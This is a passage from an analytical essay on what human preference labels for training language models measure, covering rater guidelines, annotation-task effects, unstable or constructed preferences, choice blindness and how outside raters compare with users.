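The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation require raters to do almost everything in the table above. A helpful response should answer "the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", so raters have to work out what the user wanted. They also have to judge whether statements are true. For most tasks, they apply a policy that ranks truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. In borderline cases, they should pick the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them, which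 is close to stating their own preference.

The raters' instructions also changed between stages: helpfulness to the user came first when they labelled the training data, but not in the final evaluation. Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and one response provides it while the other refuses. A rater following the instructions could choose the first response for the training data and the second in the final evaluation, even though neither the rater's taste nor the user's wishes had changed.

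Coyne argues that instructions like these leave raters unsure whether to apply company policy, their own standards or those of the community, and that this may partly explain why raters often disagree. However, all 19 contractors who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Even so, two raters can each find the instructions clear and interpret them differently.

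In Anthropic's 2022 project, Bai and colleagues gave raters more freedom, largely letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. These crowd workers wrote their own messages to a model and, at each turn, chose one of two responses to continue the conversation. The researchers selected workers mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations, and did not remove anyone for disagreeing with them. When the researchers later checked, they and the workers agreed only about 63% of the time.

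Bai and colleagues call this 63% agreement between workers and researchers poor. Low agreement would be a serious problem if the workers' job was to extend the researchers' judgment. But Coyne classifies the project as one that used raters for evidence, partly because Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". If the workers knew things about helpfulness that the researchers didn't, some disagreement would be welcome. We can't tell from this figure whether the workers were careless or had noticed something the researchers missed.

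The workers wrote the prompts, so these are users' own labels. In its guidelines, Anthropic told them to ask whether a response was a reasonable attempt to "help me", but many probably didn't need the help. Anthropic suggested tasks to try, such as pasting in a news article and asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points. Someone who makes up a request can judge whether a response meets it, but has less at stake than someone who has to use the result.

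The guidelines also set firm rules that workers should be suspicious of statistics and web links, and should prefer a polite refusal when a request was highly inappropriate, even if they would have enjoyed a rude answer. Anthropic also discussed difficult cases with its regular workers on Slack. Coyne thinks this diluted their independent judgment, though perhaps unavoidably.

In the other half of the project, workers tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and then chose the *more harmful* response. The first round of data contained 42,000 of these comparisons and 44,000 about helpfulness. A worker who picked the more convincing advice on robbing a bank was identifying what the model should avoid. We can't infer what the worker liked from that choice unless we know what question the worker was answering.

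In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) come closest to asking people what they themselves prefer. To study disagreement, they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to language models about subjects of their choice. For some conversations, the researchers asked participants to raise something that mattered to them or that people in their community would disagree about. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what made a response good.

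PRISM's UK and US samples roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity, so they could provide evidence about what people in those countries prefer. However, the dataset as a whole leans towards white, Western and educated participants, and all participants spoke English. PRISM did not give them authority in Coyne's sense, because no developer had promised to follow their ratings.

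Before the conversations, participants rated how important they thought qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity were in general. Afterwards, they rated how much each quality had influenced their choice of response. The two sets of ratings were only weakly related. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversation, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the relationship. For example, a participant might value creativity in general but not need it when asking about a tax form. So even researchers who ask people for their own preferences have to decide whether they want to measure general principles or choices in a particular conversation.

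More recent guidelines can be quite specific. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, from 2025, tells raters to call one response "much better" than another if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, if only one follows all the instructions, or if the two differ greatly in readability and formatting. A rater who barely cares about formatting could correctly record a strong preference because of it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the participant who called the generic answer about a presentation "much better" was describing a personal reaction. Anyone who combined the two datasets would be treating these labels as equivalent.

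Companies that supply raters have rulebooks too. Surge AI hires contractors who help train models such as Claude. According to Futurism, the magazine *Inc.* obtained Surge AI's safety guidelines, last updated in July 2024, which cover subjects including medical advice, hate speech and violence. A contractor following them would be applying a policy even when asked only which response was better.

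### How the task changes the label

Experiments confirm that raters label the same material differently when the task changes. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The other two said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, but only one of those groups received detailed guidelines.

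| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking about "criteria" made little difference by itself. People given only a short definition agreed with each other about as much as people giving their personal view, and within both groups, people tended to disagree about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance fall back on their own opinions. They applied a shared standard only when they had detailed guidelines. Many instructions for preference raters use broad terms such as "helpful" with little explanation, so raters may be giving personal opinions even when a developer thinks they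 are following a policy.

The high agreement in the last row doesn't make those labels better for every purpose. A social media company needs such labels if it wants software to enforce its rules. A researcher studying what people find hateful would do better with the personal answers, because disagreement between raters is part of the finding. Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing one of these aims at the start, since labels collected with vague instructions serve neither well.

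Pursuing agreement for its own sake can produce labels that don't reflect what most people think. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The coders agreed closely, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. The coders may have applied the scheme perfectly, in which case the labels were valid for the scheme but poor evidence of what viewers consider violent.

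People also judge differently when they know they are enforcing a rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Some participants only said whether certain features were present, such as whether a meal was high in sugar. The researchers counted an item as breaking the rule if a participant had ticked any of three features. Other participants read the rule and said directly whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item in each condition.

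The answers of participants who only ticked features implied more violations. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling people what the features were for, such as judging whether clothes suited an office, did not remove the difference. Apparently people hesitate to say someone has broken a rule even when they would accept the facts that amount to breaking it.

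Part of the gap may come from how the researchers combined the features. If a participant wrongly ticks each of three features 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of harmless items will count as violations. Balagopalan and colleagues found that participants who knew the rule reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, which suggests that combining them isn't the whole explanation. But those participants ticked features to explain a verdict they had already given, so someone who saw no violation had little reason to tick any.

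Whatever its cause, the difference also appeared in models trained on the feature labels, which found more violations than people who judged the rule directly. A chatbot developer could run into the same problem by asking raters whether a response contains medical advice and then treating every "yes" as a breach of its policy. Raters who saw the policy might decide that some of those responses comply. The experiment didn't test chatbot responses, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

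In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students from a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's RLHF dataset in two ways. In one task, the students rated each response on its own, from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose the better one or said that they had no preference. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

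Agreement between students was similar in both tasks, with a kappa of 0.38 when the researchers worked out preferences from the ratings and 0.40 when students chose directly. But a student's ratings and direct choice gave the same result (A, B or no preference) only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases they favoured opposite responses, and in 28% one showed a preference and the other didn't. The pairs that students strongly disagreed about were mostly different in the two tasks.

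Dsouza and Kovatchev think the two tasks may measure related but different things. Perhaps comparing responses side by side draws attention to differences that don't matter much when each is read alone. However, each student did each task only once. People often change their answers even when the question stays the same, so a student who repeated the direct choice might also have matched their first answer only some of the time. To find out how much the format matters, researchers would need to have students repeat each task as well as switch between them.

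### When a rater's feelings are beside the point

Someone defending preference labels could accept all of this and still reject the comparison with emotion. A referee who awards a penalty against the team she supports hasn't made a mistake about her loyalties. Likewise, a rater who follows the guidelines against their own taste has done the job correctly. If the label is meant to apply a policy to new cases or provide evidence about a fact, it doesn't have to match the rater's feelings.

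This reply holds for the labels it covers. Asking InstructGPT's contractors whether they enjoyed the responses they chose would be a poor way to check whether they had followed OpenAI's instructions. Similarly, observers' emotion labels can be good evidence of how a voice sounds even when the speaker feels something else.

But labels still have to match their intended target, and they don't always. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them about invented web links, but Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work, even though these are among the easiest falsehoods to check. Those labels were poor evidence about honesty, whatever the workers felt.

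Designers can also disagree with one another, which makes their judgment an unclear standard for raters to match. Ouyang and colleagues mention an earlier study of summaries in which researchers agreed only about 73% of the time. If designers disagree that often, a rater can't match all of them, and a rater who disagrees with one designer may be agreeing with another. Designers could settle on a joint answer for each test item, but they would then be measuring agreement with a compromise that some of them had argued against.

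Raters' own views also affect the labels where the guidelines don't settle the choice. No set of guidelines covers every prompt, and InstructGPT's raters had instructions to use their best judgment when the criteria conflicted. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that people with little guidance rely on personal opinion. A developer may therefore get labels that follow its policy where the policy applies and reflect the raters' tastes elsewhere, with no record of which are which.

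The reply also limits what a model can be said to learn from preference labels. If raters were applying a company's policy, a model trained on their labels has learned that policy as they understood it, and if they were judging facts, it has learned what they believed to be true. In neither case has it learned "human preferences", which most readers would take to mean what people in general want. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, although other researchers often speak of "human preferences" or "human values", the preferences used to train InstructGPT reflect a particular group of contractors doing a paid job under instructions.

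The policy expresses human preferences because its designers are human, but only in the sense that a company's dress code expresses human preferences about clothing. The dress code doesn't show what employees or customers would choose. If a defender says the policy aims to give users what they want, then the target is users' preferences, and a mismatch with those would count against the labels even if a mismatch with the raters' own feelings did not.

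Another defence is that people like the results. Contractors who had produced none of the training labels strongly preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from. This is good evidence that the training did more than copy the quirks of the original contractors. But the new contractors came from the same hiring companies and were also doing paid evaluation for OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 about testing a model with the same people who trained it, because success would not show that their judgments captured "what we really care about". Using new contractors only partly addresses this worry if both groups do the same job in the same way.

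Coyne warns, without accusing any particular company of deception, about developers who present raters as independent experts or as representatives of the public while controlling the raters' judgments. If the model then causes harm, the raters may appear partly responsible. A developer who openly says that its raters apply company policy avoids this problem, and people who dislike the policy know to blame the developer.

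If preference labels only need to follow a policy, they don't need to come from people. In constitutional AI, designers write a set of principles and a language model decides which response fits them better. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI had fired several contractors for secretly using a chatbot to do their work. If any of them were supplying preference labels meant only to match a policy, a label that the chatbot got right would be as valid as a person's, though it would not be evidence of what the contractor preferred.

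## Whether raters hold a stable preference to report

A rater can report which response they like better only if they have a preference. Unlike a speaker's emotion, that preference may not exist until someone asks about it. The label is the same whether the rater had a firm favourite, worked one out on the spot or picked at random.

### Answers from people with no opinion

Political scientists ran into this problem with opinion surveys. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions across repeated interviews. On several issues, their earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and had answered more or less at random. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

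Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many preference labels may be non-attitudes too. They cite evidence that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. Raters also have another reason to answer, because they are paid to choose.

Christopher Achen's *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) offers a different explanation for unstable answers. Survey questions are often vague, so people with settled opinions may still answer differently from one interview to the next. If so, much of the instability comes from error in the survey, not from a lack of opinions.

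Random answers from people with no opinion can produce the same results as errors by people who have one. Suppose researchers ask a yes-or-no question twice. If 40% of people have a firm opinion and the other 60% answer as if tossing a coin, 70% will give the same answer both times, because all of the 40% and half of the 60% will repeat themselves. If instead everyone has an opinion but each answer misreports it 18% of the time, both answers will be right for 67% of people and both wrong for 3%, again 70% in total.

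A rater who picks response A on Monday and response B on Thursday may have no preference between them, or may prefer A and have misread it on Thursday. Asking again would help identify the rater's preference only if they have one.

### Preferences that depend on the question

A rater can also start without a preference and form a real one while reading. Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often do this, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A different question might therefore lead the same person to a different preference.

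Some of the best-known evidence comes from gambling experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971. In an invented example, one bet gives a 90% chance of winning $10 and another gives a 10% chance of winning $90, so each is worth $9 on average. Someone might choose the safer bet. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, the same person might say $8 for the safer one and $12 for the long shot, putting a higher value on the bet they didn't choose.

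Psychologists call it a preference reversal when people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Carelessness alone would produce errors in both directions, but people choose the safer bet and overprice the long shot much more often than they do the opposite.

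Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for similar conflicts in judgments of chatbot responses. People rated single responses from 1 to 7. In a separate task, annotators compared pairs of the same responses and either picked one or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated response in each pair had also won the direct comparison. The ratings and comparisons conflicted for 58% of 500 pairs. If people had answered at random and used the three options equally often, the figure would have been 67%.

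Many of these conflicts may be mild, even though the result sounds close to guesswork. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, and people often gave the maximum of 7, so the two responses in a pair probably often got equal ratings. Someone who thinks both responses deserve a 7 can still find one slightly better when asked to choose. Bansal and colleagues would count that as a conflict, though it isn't a contradiction. Among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, only 12% of cases were outright reversals.

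Some conflicts between ratings and comparisons look like preference reversals. In one example, annotators gave the denser response a higher rating but preferred the more accurate one when comparing the two. Seeing both together may have made an error easier to notice. People also saw the responses in pairs with conflicting labels as closer in quality, so a small change in what a rater noticed could have changed the result.

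The form of the question also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few from people. Each scoring model then picked the best of several responses from the same language model. When people judged the picks by comparison, the comparison-trained system's win rate was 11.2 points above the original language model's, and the ratings-trained system's was 5.3 points above it. When people judged by rating, the two systems were almost tied, with gains of 4 points for the comparison-trained system and 5 for the ratings-trained one.

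### People who scored the same exchange twice

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for unstable answers in two datasets. The first was PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' collection of slider ratings. The second came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful and accurate answer would be. These are judgments of harm, not preferences between responses, but a rater could be just as unsure of them.

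Ghafouri and colleagues used text-similarity software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

The PRISM figure includes many pairs that people had good reason to score differently. The appendix shows that 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the rater scored two different responses to the same prompt and may have liked one more.

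The paper also reports that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%, but it is close to the appendix's 55% for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. PRISM participants scored up to four models' answers to the same opening prompt, so this pool may be mostly pairs of different answers to the same prompt. If so, the 55% mostly reflects people liking some answers more than others, which is what the scores were meant to measure.

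Exact repeats are better evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 with the same prompt, response and model. The two scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One person typed "Hello" and scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, a container hidden for treasure hunters to find.

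The researchers then sorted the 44 cases by the likely cause of the inconsistency. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind the scores, as with "Hello". They called it a constructed preference if there were several reasonable ways to judge the response. One participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could seem balanced or evasive. They put other cases down to apparent confusion or inattention, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt. The last category was for real but unsettled opinions.

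| Content of the exchange | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Confusion or inattention | Unsettled opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Matters of taste or judgment | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Ethics or politics | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Requests to write or produce something | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
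| All | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 44 |

The 57% in the bottom row is a share of 44 exact repeats that the researchers chose because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how many labels overall are non-attitudes. The researchers don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, and they acknowledge that their method can't show how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. The 44 cases would be a minor problem if 400 other repeats had matched closely, but a serious one if there were only ten others.

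Ghafouri and colleagues also treat the strong link between content and category as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but they used the content to assign the categories. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes. The table therefore mostly reflects their assumptions. They acknowledge that the sorting required interpretation and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

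Some participants may still have had stable preferences. In PRISM's opening turns, they scored each response alongside up to three others. A participant with stable preferences could therefore give the same "Hi there!" a high score beside three clumsy greetings and a low one beside three charming ones. The researchers also didn't require the earlier conversation to match. In one of their examples, a participant asked "Do you want to change the topic?" during a discussion of slavery, where the rest of the conversation could easily affect how the answer came across.

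The slider probably added some error. PRISM's designers hid the number from participants, so nobody could deliberately repeat an earlier score, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale makes a person's scores noisier. Four of the nine PRISM cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, the midpoint, which could indicate little effort. None of this easily explains a swing from 89 to 15 on a factual answer, but a slip, a lapse of attention or having no opinion could each produce one.

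### Similar requests with different harm ratings

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar requests. Only seven pairs were similar enough. The researchers judged three pairs equivalent, and in the other four they judged one request more harmful. In one of those four, both requests were for a story about children tormenting a cat, but one version was more graphic.

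But the 36% inconsistency rate covers all seven pairs, including the four that should have received different ratings. According to the appendix, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" someone rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher. The researchers counted those answers as consistent in their follow-up analysis. Removing them would leave 134 inconsistent cases out of 673, or 20%.

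The follow-up analysis is a fairer test. On the three equivalent pairs, 71% of people's ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. On the other four pairs, 8% of ratings were clearly in the wrong direction. For instance, one person rated the milder cat story 100 and the graphic one 6, though they may have briefly confused the ends of the scale.

In the most extreme example, one person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. The average ratings also differed, at 80 and 65, so a few erratic raters weren't the only cause. The difference in wording seems to have shifted people's ratings in the same direction. Perhaps "ignoring alarms" sounded more dangerous than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

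The three pairs may not all be equivalent. One pair consists of two requests about finding weaknesses in software. One asks how a researcher would do it "without exploiting them", and the other asks for "detailed steps". Elsewhere, Ghafouri and colleagues say that a request should count as less harmful if it signals a safe purpose. By that rule, people had a reason to rate these two requests differently. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper says independent checks would help.

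People were much more consistent on the third pair, two harmless questions about the education of executives at the bank Goldman Sachs. 89% rated the two within 15 points of each other, although one was about senior executives in general and the other about the chief executive. Hardly anyone needs to construct an opinion about whether such questions are dangerous.

### Whether steadier raters judge differently

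Ghafouri and colleagues claim in their abstract that filtering out highly inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings in PluriHarms by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendices support smaller effects.

For this analysis, they measured inconsistency differently. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated the variance of each person's ratings within a theme. They then divided it by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means someone's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

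A high ratio doesn't mean that someone changed their mind, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. It may even reflect careful judgment. Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write requests on each topic that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Their instructions to the model included an example about locks, from asking how a lock works to asking for a fast, quiet way to pick a house lock without leaving a trace. Someone who rated these 5 and 95 would be telling them apart sensibly, but the gap would add to their "inconsistency".

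The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. Dropping the less steady half would move the overall average by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

Even this gap could partly come from how people use the scale. A strict rater who gives every request in a dangerous theme between 90 and 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues adjust for scale use by comparing each person with their own typical variance. This would account for someone who rates everything high, but not for someone who rates dangerous themes near 100 and innocent ones near 0. That person's ratings vary widely overall but hardly at all within a theme, so they would look exceptionally consistent. If most of the themes are dangerous, they would also have a high average.

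To test how verdicts changed, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority view, with a score of 50 dividing harmful from harmless. Drawing only from the steadier half of raters flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less steady half flipped it on 11 prompts. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. But a developer who filtered out the less steady raters would see only the 17 flips.

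Some of those flips would probably have happened no matter which raters were removed. If 52 out of 100 people call a prompt harmful, a randomly chosen half of them will have a majority the other way about 27% of the time. PluriHarms has many such close calls because its makers chose mostly borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove raters at random, so we can't tell how many of the 17 flips happened because the removed raters were unsteady.

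Most people's ratings varied less within a theme than random ratings would have, which suggests that they weren't just guessing. The researchers also found no clear split between good and bad raters, and people's backgrounds and personalities barely predicted their ratios. If the ratio picks up unsteady judgment, most raters probably show it to some degree, and a developer couldn't avoid it by screening out one kind of person.

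### When someone switches the chosen response

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if a response they had rejected was presented as their choice. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's RLHF data. After half of the comparisons, the next page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the worker to explain the choice. On four of these ten pages, the response was the one the worker had rejected. Workers could no longer see the other response and had no A or B label to check.

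Participants pointed out the switch in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never did. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of the switches as they happened.

Many participants explained a choice they hadn't made. One had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The page then showed the rejected response as the participant's choice, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. Someone who so readily defends a response they rejected may never have had much of a preference.

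But someone who misses the switch may still have had a preference when they chose. They may have preferred one response for good reasons and then forgotten which one it was, especially after reading several similar ones.

The explanations suggest that some preferences did survive. Wu had language models work out which response each explanation was about, then checked their work.

| What the participant wrote after a switch | Cases | Share |
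|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only vague praise, such as "Good response" | 71 | 35.5% |

In more than a third of cases, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice while looking at the response they had rejected, so they evidently remembered something they had liked about the one they chose. Only 21% clearly adopted reasons for the rejected response. The vague answers could have come from people who had no preference or from people who didn't feel like writing much.

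Some participants may also have noticed the switch and kept quiet. Nine who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards. An online worker might reasonably assume that the page had a bug and carry on. Wu argues that whether they noticed makes no difference, because people who notice but don't object still corrupt the training signal. In ordinary labelling, however, nobody switches the responses, and the platform has already saved the original choice. Wu also tested the effect of swapping labels before training, which is a separate question.

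Other choice-blindness studies offer stronger support for the idea that preferences are constructed. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a switched face favoured it in later choices, and in which switching people's answers about politics changed how they intended to vote. If believing that you chose something makes you like it more, choosing can help to create a preference as well as reveal one. Even so, a preference that can be changed later may have been real at the time. A more direct test is to show people both responses again and see whether they make the same choice.

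### What 68% agreement means

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test of this kind, in which ten people were retested after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. The error rate for a single label can be lower than the remaining 32%, because a mismatch occurs even if only one of the two answers differs from the person's usual preference.

Suppose someone has a favourite in each pair and picks it with probability $p$ every time, independently of their earlier answer. They will give the same answer twice if they pick the favourite both times, which has probability $p^2$, or the other response both times, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. The expected agreement $a$ is therefore

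$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If $p$ is 0.8, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the level of agreement in the study. We can also solve the equation for $p$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

Participants had originally marked each favourite as either "much better" or "slightly better", and the table applies the formula to each group.

| Original answer | Same response favoured again | Agreement | Implied $p$ |
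|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 |

On this model, a single label would match the person's usual preference about four times in five. But the same 68% would appear if people had a fixed favourite in 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, since half of the remaining 64% would match by chance. Converse and Achen disagreed over the same question, and two or even three answers per pair can't settle it, because under both models all three would match 52% of the time. Four answers would all match 44% of the time with fixed favourites and coin tosses, and 41% of the time with usual preferences.

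The sample is also too small for precise conclusions. If we treat the 75 choices as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 77%. The real uncertainty is larger because each person contributed several choices. Agreement on the slight preferences was not reliably better than the 50% expected from random choices, and the difference in agreement between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance.

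Ties make the figures harder to interpret. Participants could say that two responses were "about the same", but none of the 75 original answers was a tie. The study counts a match only when someone favours the same response both times, so a second answer of "about the same" presumably counted as a mismatch, even though moving there from "slightly better" is a much smaller change than switching sides. Because the formula does not account for ties, it may understate how consistent people were. In the full dataset, 18% of the judgments were ties. People who answered at random but gave ties at that rate would have favoured the original response again only 41% of the time.

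However, the researchers selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, which may have made the choices easier to repeat. Some people may also have remembered their first answers. We therefore can't assume that paid raters comparing two very similar responses would reach 68%.

Emotion labels can be just as inconsistent. Observers of the gaming sessions, for example, struggled to reproduce their own activation ratings. Nobody doubted that the players had felt something because of this, since the players could report their own feelings. When raters report their own preferences, however, their answers are usually the only evidence that those preferences exist.

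### Why unsteady answers can still be useful

Defenders of preference labels can accept that some answers are unstable and still point out that many comparisons are easy. If one response answers the question and the other only repeats it, most attentive raters will pick the same one on any day. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many such judgments probably reflect stable preferences. The other studies also fit this view. Ratings and choices conflicted more often when people saw the responses as close in quality, and raters repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, though the retest was small.

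Answers that vary can also reflect a real leaning. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts, and accept that it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. With enough answers, such a leaning becomes clear. If someone picks their favourite 80% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will match that favourite 94% of the time. Developers rarely ask one person the same question five times, but they train on thousands of comparisons, and random errors in different directions partly cancel out.

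This defence works less well for constructed preferences, because the errors may all be in the same direction. More ratings of the two reactor requests would make the estimate of their 15-point difference more precise, but wouldn't show which wording measured harm better. Similarly, if comparing responses side by side makes raters pay more attention to accuracy, more comparisons will strengthen that effect. Developers might welcome the added attention to accuracy, but they would be learning what people prefer when they compare responses, and most chatbot users see only one.

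Dropping the least stable answers probably makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also leaves little information about close calls. Because people repeated their slight preferences less often, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better", which left 291 of the 673 comparisons in which people had picked a side. As chatbots improve and fewer responses are obviously bad, close calls may make up more of what developers need raters to judge.

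## Whether outside raters choose as the user would

A rater with a firm preference may still pick a response that the user who wrote the prompt would have rejected, much as a listener can misread what a speaker feels. Researchers have recently collected labels from users themselves, so we can check how often outside raters, human or model, choose as the user did.

### What an outsider doesn't know

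Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet. They know that the carpet is wool, that salt didn't work and that their landlord is coming tomorrow. A paid rater sees only the question and might prefer a thorough response that begins with salt. Users can also find out whether the advice worked, but they usually label the response before then, so their label doesn't reflect the outcome unless someone asks them again afterwards.

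*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) tested the effect of supplying some of this missing information. Researchers generated plausible context for vague prompts, written as follow-up questions and answers, and showed it to evaluators. Agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, and the context sometimes reversed the ranking of two models. Perhaps evaluators had been imagining different users when they had no context. But the added context was invented too, so the higher agreement doesn't show that evaluators chose what a real user would have chosen.

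An outsider could also learn about a user from earlier conversations, but these are easy to misread. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model list facts about users from real chat logs, then asked annotators to check them. The model listed a user as learning French because of one translation request, and someone as having five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter. The annotators were outsiders too, so they could judge only whether the conversations supported what the model had listed.

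Web search companies have long faced this problem, because they pay people to judge results for other people's searches. *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease) compared the judgments of assessors who had written a query with those of assessors who hadn't, using queries from the assessors' own recent searches. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas and Craswell, 2023) used feedback from real searchers to choose a language model and prompt whose judgments agreed with that feedback. The model was as accurate as human labellers, but rewording the prompt changed its accuracy unpredictably, so the researchers still needed searchers' feedback to check it.

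### Participants and readers of the same conversations

Svikhnushina and Pu compared chatbot users' ratings with those of outside readers. They took 1,920 conversations from an earlier study, in which people had talked to one of four chatbots and then rated it for qualities such as empathy and politeness. In 2023, they had three other crowd workers read each conversation and answer the same questions. They also had GPT-4 rate the conversations. The table shows how well each set of ratings correlated with the users' own.

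| | Human readers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual conversations | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Average scores | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The readers' ratings poorly predicted how a participant had rated a particular conversation. Their average scores for each chatbot correlated much more strongly with the participants' averages, but one unusual chatbot may account for much of that 0.97 correlation. The readers' ratings clearly separated only one chatbot from the rest, and when Svikhnushina and Pu correlated rankings instead of scores, the correlation fell to 0.61 and was not statistically significant. Participants' ratings also depended on whether the conversation was about something happy or sad, a difference that didn't show up in the readers' ratings.

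The readers barely agreed with one another either. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. This differs from the social media posts described earlier, whose readers agreed more with each other than with the author. Here, much of the problem may be random error, which averaging can reduce. If one reader's rating has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ readers has reliability

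$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

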